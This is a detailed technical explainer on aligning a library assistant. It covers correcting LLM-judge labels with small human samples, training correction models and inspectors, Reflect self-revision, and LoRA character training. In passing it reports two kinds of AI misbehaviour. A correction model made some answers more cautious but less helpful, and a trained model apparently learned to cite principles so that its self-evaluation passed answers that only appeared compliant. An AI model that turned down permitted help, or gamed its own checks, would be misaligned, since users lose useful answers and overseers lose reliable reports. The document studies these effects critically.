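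When the human and the judge agree on a pair, the bracket is zero and the pair adds nothing to $B$. When they disagree, let $m_j$ be the margin by which the model in training favours the judge's choice. Because $\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m) = m$, the bracket equals $-m_j$. Subtracting $B$ therefore adds $w_j m_j/n$ to the loss, and training pushes the model away from the judge's choice. With 400 human-labelled pairs and 10,000 judge-labelled ones, each disagreement counts 25 times as much as an ordinary judge-labelled pair.

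This term has no lower limit, so a flexible model could keep lowering the loss by memorising a few disagreements, without learning anything about other pairs. Xia and colleagues' guarantees rule this out by assuming bounded rewards and a limited class of models. In practice, a team should hold out some human labels and stop training when results on them no longer improve.

The weights matter when the human-labelled answers come from a different source, such as a public dataset:

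$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_1 \mid x)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ is the model that wrote the judge-labelled answers and $\pi_{\text{Hum}}$ is the model that wrote the human-labelled answers. If $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ is three times as likely as $\pi_{\text{Hum}}$ to write the first answer and half as likely to write the second, the pair counts $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ times. These ratios can become extreme for long answers, and companies often don't disclose the probabilities for their commercial models. The librarians can avoid both problems by drawing their human sample at random from the pairs the judge has labelled.

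Xia and colleagues also bound how far the trained model can fall short of the best one. The term that depends on the human sample grows with $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree and $n$ is the number of human labels. Halving the disagreement rate therefore reduces this term as much as doubling the number of human labels.

### What the experiments found

Xia and colleagues mostly simulated the judge. They flipped 40% of a dataset's labels at random, then restored the true labels on 20% of the pairs. Ordinary DPO on the mixture therefore still trained on labels that were about one-third wrong. In a more realistic test on dialogue, the small model Qwen3-1.7B served as the judge and the larger Qwen3-30B stood in for people. The two models agreed on 62.43% of pairs.

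The table gives win rates against the starting model for film reviews, and against the dataset's reference answers for summaries and dialogue with flipped labels.

| Task | Starting model | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | – | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 47.8% | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, flipped labels | 44.0% | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
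| Dialogue, small model as judge | 48.3% | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

On summaries and dialogue with randomly flipped labels, debiased DPO closed about 90% of the gap between training on the mixed labels and training on the true ones. With the small model as judge, it closed about 60%. Random flips are probably easier to correct because they weaken every preference without favouring any kind of answer, whereas a real judge's errors favour some kinds, such as longer answers.

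The experiments also lack a comparison with DPO trained only on the pairs with true labels, so they don't show how much the judge's labels added to the human ones. They also used human labels for a fifth of the 10,000 pairs. That is 2,000 labels, five times what the librarians plan to produce.

### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

Most pairs in a random sample are ones the judge already labeled correctly. To correct individual labels, a team would do better to have people check the pairs the judge probably got wrong.

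Disagreement among model votes is a simple guide to how many people should label each item. For *CropReward* (2026), a dataset on how best to crop photographs, researchers collected five model votes on each of 106,995 pairs. They assigned two people to a pair when the votes were unanimous, four when they split four to one or three, one and one, and six when the split was closer. People supplied every final label, and the votes determined only how many people judged each pair.

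Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, let people label far fewer pairs. Their procedure repeats these steps:

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and the team trains a reward model on its labels.
2. The team sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support GPT-4o's label. Pairs at the top fit the general pattern, and pairs at the bottom contradict it.
3. The team reverses the labels at the very bottom without asking anyone, and people label the pairs just above them.
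4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the better-supported automatic ones. The team leaves out many of the uncertain pairs at first and admits more of them in later rounds.

On Anthropic's public preference data, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% after people labelled 6% of the pairs. On summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people labelled 7%. Gains were much smaller when people labelled the same number of randomly chosen pairs. In a test with the weaker GPT-4o mini as the first labeller, five rounds raised accuracy on Anthropic's data from 75.0% to 87.7%. Accuracy reached only 75.7% without human labels, and only 75.8% with the same number of human labels but without the repetition and filtering in the last step.

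Xu and colleagues used a reward model to change some of the "human" labels in these results. They considered the original labels noisy, so they trained the model on them and flipped every label it contradicted, 25% of the total for Anthropic's data and 20% for summaries. They then treated the resulting labels as the truth, which should favor a method that also uses a reward model to find mistakes. Also, 6% of Anthropic's 161,000 pairs is still almost 10,000 labels.

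The method also assumes that the judge's mistakes look unusual. If the library's judge consistently rates confident answers above candid ones, the reward model will learn to do the same, and the mistakes will rank at the top of the list, where nobody checks them. The correct labels may even rank at the bottom, where the procedure reverses them. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a sample from the top, less than 0.1% of the data. For 5,000 pairs that would be fewer than five, so the librarians should check many more.

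Miranda, Wang and colleagues took another approach in *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), which Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Who Should We Listen to More?* Their method, HyPER, predicts how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mixture of human and automatic labels, then chooses the mixture with the best prediction. It rates pairs by how useful they are for training, not by how uncertain the judge is. A team using HyPER needs its predictions to hold for the team's own data. Miranda and colleagues tested it on reward models and on picking the best of several answers, but not on DPO.

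### Keeping the sample fair

Targeting creates a problem for the correction, because people no longer see a representative sample of the judge's errors. Suppose 500 of the library's 5,000 pairs are doubtful. The librarians label 250 of these and 150 of the other 4,500, and find that the judge is wrong on 100 and 6 of them respectively. The raw error rate is 106 out of 400, or 26.5%. But each doubtful pair in the sample stands for two pairs, and each of the others stands for 30, so the rate for the whole dataset is

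$$\frac{100 \times 2 + 6 \times 30}{5{,}000} = 7.6\%$$

This works only if the team draws the pairs at random with known probabilities. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* makes a separate random draw for each pair, with a lower probability for pairs that are expensive to label. No group's probability should fall to zero. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves that estimates lose their usual precision if human sampling gradually stops, even with help from a judge.

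People can also give different kinds of answers, which cost different amounts. A librarian might decide a case from scratch, or only pick the better of two model-written verdicts. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for dividing a fixed budget between full labels and such comparisons.

A small human sample can improve the judge as well as measure it. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), researchers retrieved up to eight examples from a set of trusted labels and gave them to the model along with each new pair. The librarians could do the same, but they would need to estimate the judge's remaining error on pairs that were not used as examples.

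### Whose judgements to collect

All these methods treat "people" as one group. Readers may disagree about a value such as evenness, and a judge may predict some of them better than others. Ding and colleagues therefore choose both which pair to ask about and which person to ask.

In their setting, a small model estimates the probability $p$ that a particular person prefers the first answer. Three larger models make the same estimate, and their average is $\mu$. The expected squared error of the small model's estimate is then

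$$s = \mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $\mu = 0.8$, $s$ is 0.16. If the larger models average 0.3 instead, it is 0.46, and a human label would probably correct more. The value of asking person $i$ about this pair is approximately

$$\frac{s}{M} \times w_i \times (U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho - 1}$$

where $M$ is the number of pairs per person, $w_i$ is a priority the developer assigns, and $U_i$ is how accurately the current labels capture the person's preferences, with 1 as the maximum. The constant $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. When $\rho$ is 1, the last factor disappears. When it is −5, a person with a $U_i$ of 0.77 counts about 1.6 times as much as one with 0.87. The method picks the most valuable question, updates that person's $U_i$ and repeats until the budget runs out.

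Ding and colleagues tested this on invented people with synthetic preferences, revealing the true labels for 20% of the comparisons. They doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the people and set $\rho$ to −5. After DPO training, their method achieved 75–86% of the improvement expected from true labels on every comparison, compared with 50–59% for BAL-PM, an existing method for choosing labels. The two methods differed in average accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on a 100-point scale. In a small study, 13 people ranked the trained models' answers by how well they suited the invented people. Their method and full labelling had about the same average rank, but full labelling came first more often (37.9% against 27.3%).

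The priorities had little effect on the trained models. In the two datasets where Ding and colleagues varied them, no measure changed by more than 0.13 points across four settings. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding labels that are likely to be wrong, and less from deciding whose labels matter most. Finding them depends on the larger models being right where the small one is wrong. If all four models make the same mistake about a person, $s$ stays low and nobody asks that person.

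Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size. The first group chooses an answer 80% of the time and the second 20%, but the model predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second. The actual and predicted averages are both 50%, so the average error is zero and subtracting it changes nothing. If supporters and opponents of the bypass road see evenness differently, the librarians should estimate the judge's error separately for each group. Splitting the 400 labels equally between the groups would raise the standard error from 2.2 points in the earlier example to about 3.1 for each group.

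The correction can only be as good as the human labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference labels often have no true answer to check against, and that an employer cannot directly see how carefully somebody worked. Labels for the library's own principles should come from staff who know the policy and the decided cases, since readers' preferences may differ from the policy. Two librarians could label the same 50 pairs independently, then discuss every disagreement before using the rest of the sample to correct the judge.

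## Training a correction model and its inspector

Each of the library's examples now contains a reader's question, an original answer and a corrected answer. The librarians can train both the correction model and the inspector on these examples.

### The training objective

Training a correction model is ordinary imitation training with a longer input. The model reads the question $x$ and the original answer $y_o$, and training raises the probability it gives to the corrected answer $y_c$:

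$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\big]$$

Here $\mu_\phi$ is the correction model, with weights $\phi$. According to Ji and colleagues, a team with working code for imitation training has to change only one line. The new line places the question and the original answer after an instruction that begins "Editing the following Question-Answer pair to make it more helpful and harmless". The librarians would replace "helpful and harmless" with their own value.

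Ordinary fine-tuning would instead train a model to produce the corrected answer from the question alone. The two objectives are related. Let $\pi$ be the upstream model and $\pi'$ the combined system, in which the correction model rewrites whatever the upstream model wrote. The system can reach $y_c$ from any original answer $y_k$, so its probability of giving $y_c$ is a sum over all of them:

$$\pi'(y_c \mid x) = \sum_{k} \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_k, x)\,\pi(y_k \mid x) \;\geq\; \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x)\,\pi(y_o \mid x)$$

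No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. Taking negative logarithms reverses the inequality:

$$-\log \pi'(y_c \mid x) \;\leq\; -\log \mu_\phi(y_c \mid y_o, x) \;-\; \log \pi(y_o \mid x)$$

The left side is the ordinary fine-tuning loss for the combined system. The last term on the right depends only on the upstream model, which stays fixed, so training the correction model lowers an upper bound on the ordinary loss.

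Suppose the upstream model answers the birthday question by naming the books about roses with probability 0.2, and the correction model changes that answer to the gift-receipt answer with probability 0.5. Suppose the upstream model's other answers lead to the gift-receipt answer 30% of the time. The system then gives the gift-receipt answer with probability $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.34$, for a loss of 1.08. The bound is 2.30 because it counts only the route through the roses answer, and that route has probability 0.1. If training raises the correction probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the bound falls to 1.71.

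The bound is very loose for real answers. If an answer has 50 tokens and the upstream model gives each a probability of 0.5, the last term alone is about 35, however good the correction model is. The term is even larger if the original answers in the training data come from a different model. The derivation shows that the objective is sensible, but only experiments can show whether a correction model works on a new upstream model.

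### Learning to copy first

A good correction often repeats most of the original answer. Ji and colleagues therefore start with a warm-up that trains the correction model to copy the original answer, and then train it on real corrections. They liken this to residual networks, an image-recognition design in which each block of layers passes its input along and learns only what to change.

To test the warm-up, they used 2%, 10%, 20% or 50% of their 50,000 examples for copying, then applied the correction models to the answers of four upstream models. The warm-up improved the final results. They write that it works best with "10k to 50k", but the largest share they tested was 25,000 examples, so they may have meant 10% to 50%. They also say the right share is hard to determine. For the library's 5,000 pairs, 10% to 50% would mean 500 to 2,500 copying examples, which need no labels.

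The warm-up teaches a model to copy answers whether they are flawed or sound, so the model has to learn when to copy from the main training data. In that data, Ji and colleagues left an answer unchanged if it already followed their principles. The unchanged answers to borderline questions in the library's data also teach the model when to copy.

Ji and colleagues also found a direction in a trained correction model's activations that controls how much the model rewrites. As they added more of this direction, the output went from near-copies of the original to heavy rewrites. They measured the change with the Levenshtein ratio, which is the smallest number of word fragments to insert, delete or replace to turn the original into the output, divided by the length of the original. The ratio rose almost linearly with the strength of the direction ($R^2$ of about 0.93). This shows that the extent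 of rewriting is adjustable, but it doesn't show that the model rewrites the right answers.

The librarians can use the same ratio for a simple test, by running the correction model on 200 answers they consider fine and calculating the ratio for each. Most of the ratios should be close to zero, and the librarians should read any answers whose ratios aren't.

### Whether correcting is easier than answering

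The case for a small module rests on correcting being easier than answering. In their content-and-style model, Ngweta and colleagues reduce correcting to adding a style $T_k(x)$ to the upstream model's answer $\varphi(x)$:

$$\psi(x, \varphi(x)) = \varphi(x) + T_k(x)$$

In their simulation, each input is a list of 100 random numbers. The content is $f(x) = \tanh(Wx)$, where $W$ holds 5,000 weights and $\tanh$ squeezes each of the 50 outputs to between −1 and 1. Each style is a fixed list of 50 numbers, mostly zeros, which the simulation adds to the content. With 500 examples, a simple linear method learned the shift and a set of decision trees learned to act as the inspector.

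The simulation's setup favors the argument. The shift is the same for every input, so if the data contained no noise, subtracting one original output from its aligned version would be enough to find it. Ngweta and colleagues also don't report trying to learn the content and style together from the same 500 examples. A method designed for content of the form $\tanh(Wx)$ might well have succeeded, since each output depends on only 100 weights. In real text, the words that make an answer polite also depend on its subject, so there is no fixed shift.

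Still, the idea is plausible for tone. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, an angry parent has caught a daughter watching forbidden videos, and the upstream model advises taking her tablet away. The correction model acknowledges the parent's anger and suggests a conversation about the rules, which it could do from the question and the answer alone.

Wrong facts are harder for a small correction model to detect. If the upstream model writes that a branch reopens on 3 May, nothing in the text shows whether the date is right. The correction model can add "please check with the branch", but it would have to add this to accurate dates too. The library's principle of admitting uncertainty is therefore only partly a matter of style. The correction model can learn how to express doubt, but it may not be able to identify which claims are doubtful.

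Factuality was the weakest of the three values for which Ngweta and colleagues trained correction models. They write that fixing invented facts remains difficult and may take more powerful modules. Ji and colleagues' modules improved empathy far more than factual reliability, and they made GPT-4 very slightly less factually reliable. On a mathematics test, their 7-billion-parameter module improved Llama2-7B-Chat by 12.83% but GPT-4 by only 0.11%. A small module can apparently help a weak upstream model with knowledge and reasoning, but it helps a strong one very little.

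Even large models do not correct facts and reasoning reliably. The benchmark *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested several methods that prompt a model to review its own answers. With Self-Refine, one of DeepSeek-V3's scores rose by 19.78 points, but with a version of Reflexion, all six of the model's reported scores fell, one by 25.19 points. These results show that self-review can replace right answers with wrong ones. They don't rule out a trained module, because the models tested had no special training in correction.

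### Two recipes

The two main recipes use the same objective but differ in where the corrections come from.

| | Ngweta and colleagues | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | GPT-2 Large, Pythia-1.4B, RedPajama-3B, Phi-2 | Gemma-2B, Llama 2 7B and 13B |
| Training data | About 100,000 examples for each set of values | About 50,000 examples, from 27,000 questions |
| Writer of the original answers | Falcon-40B | Eight open models |
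| Writers of the corrected answers | Falcon-40B | GPT-4 (43.19%), people (27.10%), Llama2-70B-Chat (6.69%), source not given (the rest) |
| Copying | Unchanged answers in the synthetic data | Warm-up, and unchanged answers in the main data |
| Passes over the data | About 3 | 3 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| When the correction model runs | When the inspector's score is below 0.5 | On every answer |

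The unexplained 23% of Ji and colleagues' corrections may be the answers they left unchanged. Annotators still wrote roughly 13,500 to 15,500 corrections, working in two stages, first writing a harmless answer and then one that was also helpful. A library cannot copy this step. If each correction took ten minutes, 13,500 would take 2,250 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

It can, however, use the instructions Ji and colleagues gave GPT-4, which were to remove harmful content with as few changes as possible, add no outside information, and return an answer unchanged if nothing was wrong with it. Corrections written this way stay close to the original, which should make the copying easier to learn.

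Anyone following Ngweta and colleagues' settings should count passes over the data instead of training steps. They report 2,500 steps with 16 examples each, which comes to 40,000 examples. They also report about three passes over the data, which would be closer to 300,000. The figures are consistent if several processors worked in parallel, each on its own 16 examples. On a single processor, 2,500 steps would cover less than half the data.

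The library could sensibly combine the synthetic data from Ngweta and colleagues and the warm-up from Ji and colleagues with a more recent small model than either used. Neither recipe shows whether 5,000 examples are enough, since even the smallest training set Ji and colleagues list has 20,000. The librarians can find out by training on 1,250, 2,500 and 5,000 pairs and comparing the loss on held-out pairs. If the loss is still clearly falling at 5,000, they should generate more.

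### Training the inspector

Ngweta and colleagues built each inspector from BERT, a small language model from 2018 that is better suited to classifying text than to writing it. They added an output layer for the score $s$. With the label $z = 0$ for original answers and $z = 1$ for corrected ones, training lowers the usual loss for a two-way choice:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inspector}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[z \log s + (1-z)\log(1-s)\big]$$

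An original answer that scores 0.2 has a loss of $-\log 0.8$, or 0.22, while one that scores 0.9 has a loss of $-\log 0.1$, or 2.30. Each inspector had 140,000 examples, half original and half corrected. The team trained it on 80% of them in four passes and used 14,000 to monitor progress.

An equal split is convenient for training, but it does not match the answers an inspector sees in use. Suppose 5% of the library's real answers breach privacy, and the inspector flags 90% of the breaches and 10% of the other answers. Of 1,000 answers, it flags 45 of the 50 breaches and 95 of the 950 sound answers. About two-thirds of the answers that reach the correction model need no correction, so its ability to copy still matters even with an inspector.

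The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If an inspector's scores are accurate for data that is half good and half bad, a score of 0.5 means that the answer itself gives no evidence either way. In a service where 95% of answers are sound, an answer with that score still has 19 to 1 odds of being sound. Correcting every answer below 0.5 is then right only if missing a breach is 19 times as bad as rewriting a sound answer. The librarians may decide that it is for a reader's borrowing history, but they might choose a lower threshold for evenness on contested questions.

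Training the inspector and the correction model on the same examples also leaves both with the same gaps. If no generated question comes from a reader who claims to be a police officer, for example, the inspector may give a high score to a breach in reply to such a reader, and the answer will then never reach the correction model. Ji and colleagues avoid this by running the correction model on every answer, but that takes more computing, and the correction model may still miss the breach.

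### Results across 11 upstream models

Ji and colleagues offer the widest test of a single correction model on several upstream models. For most of their scores, GPT-4 compared each original answer with its correction, and the score is the share of wins minus the share of losses:

$$\omega = \frac{N_{\text{wins}} - N_{\text{losses}}}{N_{\text{wins}} + N_{\text{losses}} + N_{\text{draws}}}$$

A score of 20% could mean 60 wins and 40 losses, so it doesn't mean that the answers became 20% better. The table shows the averages across the 11 upstream models for each size of correction model.

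| Test questions | Quality scored | 2B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional conversations | Empathy | 66.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Dialogue summaries | Reasoning | 36.4% | 55.2% | 59.8% |
| BeaverTails | Helpfulness | 17.0% | 27.6% | 22.4% |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness | 19.7% | 21.2% | 24.5% |
| HarmfulQA | Helpfulness | 18.8% | 16.1% | 17.9% |
| HarmfulQA | Harmlessness | 23.4% | 26.4% | 27.4% |
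| TruthfulQA | Reliability | 4.5% | 4.0% | 6.0% |

In their abstract, Ji and colleagues report an average helpfulness gain of 68.9% for the 7B model, but that figure averages the empathy and reasoning rows (82.5% and 55.2%). The two rows labelled helpfulness average 21.9%, the figure they give in their results section. The lower figure is the better guide for anyone who wants more useful answers to ordinary or difficult questions.

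The empathy scores are impressive but may overstate how well the method works. Ji and colleagues took 4,300 training examples from the same collection as the empathy test, so the models may have been trained directly on this kind of conversation. Larger correction models did better on empathy and summaries, but not consistently on helpfulness. The 2B model was also built from a different model family, Gemma, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size.

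Six of the 231 scores behind these averages were negative. Three were for GPT-4's reliability (−0.5%, −1.2% and −0.2% for the three sizes). The other three were for the 7B model's effect on helpfulness in HarmfulQA (−1.0% with Vicuna-33B, −5.7% with Llama2-7B-Chat and −6.6% with Llama2-70B-Chat). All three upstream models became more harmless on the same questions, so the correction model seems to have made their answers more cautious but less useful. This was a poor trade for Llama2-70B-Chat, whose harmlessness rose by only 4.1%.

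Most of these losses are small enough that they could be due to chance. The HarmfulQA test had 700 questions, and Ji and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid ties where it could. With few ties, chance could move a score by about 7 points in either direction. Small gains, such as the 2.4% in harmlessness for Llama2-70B-Chat on BeaverTails, are just as uncertain.

A preference for longer answers could also have raised some scores. Corrections more than tripled the average length of Claude 2's answers, from 26 to 90, and Claude 2 gained the most in helpfulness with the 7B model. But Llama2-70B-Chat's answers became about a quarter shorter and still gained 95.0% on empathy. Applying the 2B model raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 55.0% to 58.3% on a public test that corrects for length, a much smaller effect. Ji and colleagues also ran a double-blind comparison for four upstream models with human evaluators,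 whose scores for the 2B model came within four points of GPT-4's.

Averages don't show when the correction model edits an answer needlessly. In one test message, the user says only that they have built a shelf from odd parts. Llama2-70B-Chat congratulates the user and offers help with any questions. The 13B correction model repeats most of this, then adds a rambling sentence about supporting people who don't yet know how to achieve their goals. Checking the Levenshtein ratio on sound answers would catch such cases.

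For a team without labellers, the most relevant baseline is asking the upstream model to criticise and revise its own answer. Ji and colleagues compared their 7B correction model with two such prompts on four upstream models, and it had the best result in six of the eight comparisons. One exception was GPT-4's helpfulness, which improved by 26.56% with self-criticism and 17.47% with the correction model. The correction model did better on GPT-4's harmlessness (26.88% against 15.30%). A strong upstream model may therefore correct some of its own faults without any training.

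Once trained, a correction model can still respond to instructions. When Ji and colleagues told theirs to prioritise one quality while correcting GPT-4's answers, empathy improved by 17.71% and helpfulness by 21.73%, but harmlessness by only 0.16%. The librarians could make small adjustments this way without retraining, but they would have to test each instruction.

### Correcting one sentence at a time

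A correction model that rewrites a finished answer has to supply any missing content itself. *Stream Aligner* leaves more of that work to the upstream model. The upstream model writes one sentence, the correction model copies or rewrites it, and the upstream model continues from the corrected text. This repeats until the answer is complete.

On the birthday question, the upstream model might begin, "Your sister has reserved two books." The correction model replaces this with "I can't share anything about another reader's account." The upstream model then continues from that sentence and may suggest a gift receipt. The correction model has to recognise the breach but doesn't have to generate gift suggestions. The method requires an upstream model that can continue a partly written answer, which some commercial interfaces don't allow.

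The training examples contain a question $q$, the answer so far $p$, the next sentence $y^1$ and its correction $y^2$. The loss is the same as before, with $p$ added to the input:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \mathcal{A}(y^2 \mid y^1, q, p)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the correction model. GPT-4 and two open models wrote all the corrections, following instructions to rewrite bad sentences, improve neutral ones and keep good ones. The roughly 22,500 prompts for general questions came from Anthropic's public preference data.

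The abstract reports that a 2-billion-parameter correction model improved Llama2-70B-Chat by 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness. These scores again subtract losses from wins. Both come from round 7, and the other rounds look quite different:

| Correction round | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.9% | −30.6% |
| 3 | 76.1% | 9.7% |
| 6 | 51.0% | −12.0% |
| 7 | 41.2% | 36.0% |
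| 8 | 27.9% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 9.9% | 22.2% |

The harmlessness score was negative in six of the seven rounds before round 7, then rose by 48 points between rounds 6 and 7. *Stream Aligner* attributes the fluctuations to unstable evaluation and the later fall in helpfulness to answers becoming too wordy. A team that used these scores to choose its stopping point would probably see lower scores on new questions.

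The comparison with the earlier, whole-answer method is also doubtful. *Stream Aligner* lists gains of 21.3% and 7.2% for that method, which match Ji and colleagues' results on HarmfulQA, but the new method's test questions came from other datasets.

The results on mathematics are more convincing, because the evaluator could compare each answer with a known solution. An 8-billion-parameter correction model raised Llama3-70B-Instruct's accuracy by 3.5 points. A correction model as large as the upstream model raised it only slightly more, by 3.6 points after 15 rounds. On the smaller Llama3-8B-Instruct, correction models with 8 billion and 2 billion parameters raised accuracy by 11.3 and 6.1 points. This suggests that much of the ability came from the upstream model, which could continue correctly once the correction model repaired a wrong step.

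These gains qualify the earlier doubts about facts. A small module can improve reasoning if it can detect a bad step from the text it is given and the upstream model can do the rest. The two models still can't supply the branch's reopening date, because neither has that information.

### Evidence from newer upstream models

The upstream models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. A brief search in October 2026 found no test in which a separate correction model rewrote the answers of a leading model from 2025 or 2026, though it found related work on small open models.

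The closest work is *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS*, by Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026). They combine ideas from both recipes but build the correction models as adapters on the upstream model, so each set works only with the model it was trained on. Their upstream models include IBM's Granite 3.3 (2025). Instead of separate inspectors, they train one more adapter, a router that chooses among six kinds of harm, such as social bias and violence. They report that the router has an F1 score above 80%, a measure that combines the share of its choices that are right with the share of cases it finds. They also report better results on standard safety tests.

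Campbell and colleagues take corrections from public safety datasets, which often contain a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt. They treat the unsafe answer as the original and the safe one as the correction, so nobody has to write anything new. But the safe answer is usually a separate reply, not an edit of the unsafe one, so a model trained on such pairs learns to replace answers. That is acceptable if the whole answer is harmful, but the library needs an edit when a long, useful answer contains one sentence about a neighbour's loans.

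*Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (2026) keeps a recent upstream model, Gemma 4 E2B, fixed and trains a module of about 34 million parameters on 83,400 pairs and their paraphrases. The module changes the upstream model's scores for the next word fragment rather than rewriting finished text. During training, a penalty keeps its output close to the upstream model's where that model is already right, which serves the same purpose as learning to copy. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a fixed model with a separate small alignment module, which it trains on whole sentences. Both papers show that researchers are still interested in learning only the correction, but neither can replace a test of rewriting on a current leading model.

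Newer upstream models probably make fewer of the general mistakes that Ji and colleagues corrected, which would leave a small module less to improve. They may still break a rule specific to one library, because their developers never trained them on it, but they are also better at following written rules. So before training anything, the librarians should give the upstream model their four privacy criteria and ask it to check and revise its own answers. A correction model is worth running only if it protects privacy better than this self-revision, or equally well with less computing.

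## Other forms of module and what each costs to run

Bell and colleagues turned this kind of self-revision into a fixed procedure called Reflect. It needs written principles but no training, so it is the baseline for the other forms of module too.

The librarians can use different forms depending on whether they have access to the upstream model's weights and activations, its probabilities for the next token (word fragment), or only its text.

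### Principles in the prompt

In Reflect, the model receives all the principles with the user's question and writes an answer. It then scores that answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If the lowest score falls below a threshold $\tau$,

$$\min_i s_i < \tau$$

the model writes a critique and a revised answer. Otherwise the first answer stands. Bell and colleagues set $\tau$ to 3 and allowed one revision.

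Suppose the upstream model gives a reader an answer revealing that his neighbour has been reading about bankruptcy, then scores that answer 4 for evenness, 4 for candour and 2 for privacy. The average of 3.3 would pass, but the lowest score triggers a revision.

The table compares Reflect with simply putting the principles in the prompt. GPT-4.1 scored the answers, and a score of 1 or 2 again counts as a violation.

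| Principles | Model | Score, prompt only | Score, Reflect | Violations, prompt only | Violations, Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | GPT-4.1-Mini | 4.55 | 4.65 | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| SafeRLHF | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2.90 | 4.16 | 47.3% | 13.3% |
| SafeRLHF | Mistral 7B | 4.59 | 4.63 | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| HH-RLHF | GPT-4.1-Mini | 4.22 | 4.60 | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| HH-RLHF | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3.94 | 4.41 | 16.9% | 6.0% |
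| HH-RLHF | Mistral 7B | 3.96 | 4.18 | 13.8% | 7.7% |

The percentages are averages per principle, and the SafeRLHF set has 12 principles, so 7.7% for GPT-4.1-Mini means about 0.9 violations per answer. Reflect reduced this to about 0.4, but the average score hardly changed.

Most of the improvement comes from putting the principles in the prompt. Without them, GPT-4.1-Mini scored only 1.68 on the SafeRLHF set. If the test questions were comparable, adding the principles accounted for about 97% of the total gain, and self-revision for the rest. The low starting score is unsurprising, because some of the principles require things no model would do unprompted. Bell and colleagues also suspect that their judge gives higher scores to answers that mention each principle explicitly.

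On the SafeRLHF set, Reflect used 3,717 tokens per answer, five times as many as the prompt alone. With the more familiar principles of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it used 3.7 times as many. An adaptation of the earlier method Self-Refine, which can revise repeatedly, used 28 times as many on the SafeRLHF set. Its violation rate was 1.4%, less than half of Reflect's 3.5%, though Bell and colleagues call the two rates comparable. A library that considers every privacy breach serious might find the additional revisions worth the extra tokens.

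Reflect can also produce training data. Bell and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-Mini to imitate 1,664 revised answers, and it then scored 4.60 without any principles in its prompt. DPO on 1,364 pairs of first and revised answers raised the score only to 1.70, but they ran it with a much lower learning-rate setting and fewer passes over the data, so the result doesn't show that DPO is unsuitable.

Bell and colleagues found that using Reflect on a model trained this way can produce worse answers than using it on an ordinary model. They suspect that the trained model learned to name the principles in its answers, so its self-evaluation missed answers that only appeared to follow them.

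### An adapter trained on preference pairs

To make the better behaviour permanent in an open model, the librarians could train an adapter. The common type called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, many of these matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, with about 16.8 million weights each. With a rank $r$ of 64, $B$ is 4,096 by 64 and $A$ is 64 by 4,096. Together they contain 524,288 numbers, about 3% of the number in the full matrix. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the adapter acts.

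Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The library's pairs fit the DPO loss directly, with the corrected answer as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one. The same model with its adapter switched off serves as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. After training, the team can add the product of $A$ and $B$ to $W$, and the model runs as fast as it did before the adapter was added.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used adapters to change the character of the open models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Companies such as Anthropic use character training to shape an assistant's manner and apparent values, but don't publish the full method.

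The team wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic assistant, a loving one, one devoted to human flourishing and a deliberately malicious one. The library's constitution might include "I don't reveal what other readers borrow, even when someone has a kind reason for asking."

For the DPO step, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the constitution and wrote the preferred answers. The model in training answered the same prompts without the constitution, and its answers became the rejected ones. Some prompts came from an existing dataset. The team wrote others for each statement in the constitution and used Llama 3.3 70B to expand that list.

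The rejected answers are therefore what the model ordinarily writes. But the preferred answers come from a different model, so the pairs also reflect other differences between the two models, such as answer length or knowledge, and the adapter can learn those too.

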